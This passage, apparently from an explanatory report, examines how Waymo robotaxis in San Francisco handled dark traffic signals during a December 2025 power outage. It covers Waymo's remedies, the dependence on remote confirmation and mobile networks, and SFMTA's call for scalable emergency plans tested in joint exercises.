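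Waymo's remedies address both parts of this calculation. An internal alert now warns staff of a sudden rise in requests about dark signals, so they can act sooner. Waymo can also mark an area as blacked out, so that its cars rely more on their own readings of signals and send fewer requests. This carries some risk where a few lights still work, because a car could mistake a working signal hidden by a truck for a dark one.

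Fortune (2025) quotes Koopman as saying that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and that this was an "operational management failure". The 7,000 successful crossings are consistent with that view, but the rule that made cars wait for confirmation was also part of the design. Waymo says it adopted the rule early in its deployment and that the rule had worked in smaller outages. SFMTA reports earlier trouble with the hotline during another emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without an effective response, and Waymo addressed the problem only after a text from the mayor.

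More agents would not help if cars lost their connection. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the December outage also disrupted mobile networks. An earthquake could disrupt them across the whole city, and every car would then have to find a safe place to stop without advice. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some robotaxis in San Francisco also blocked others. Clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is hard if the software and the agents treat each car separately.

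A company can prepare for this. SFMTA wants regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that scale with fleet size and to test them in joint exercises with city agencies. Such an exercise could cut the connection to hundreds of simulated cars at once and measure how many stop where an ambulance needs to pass.
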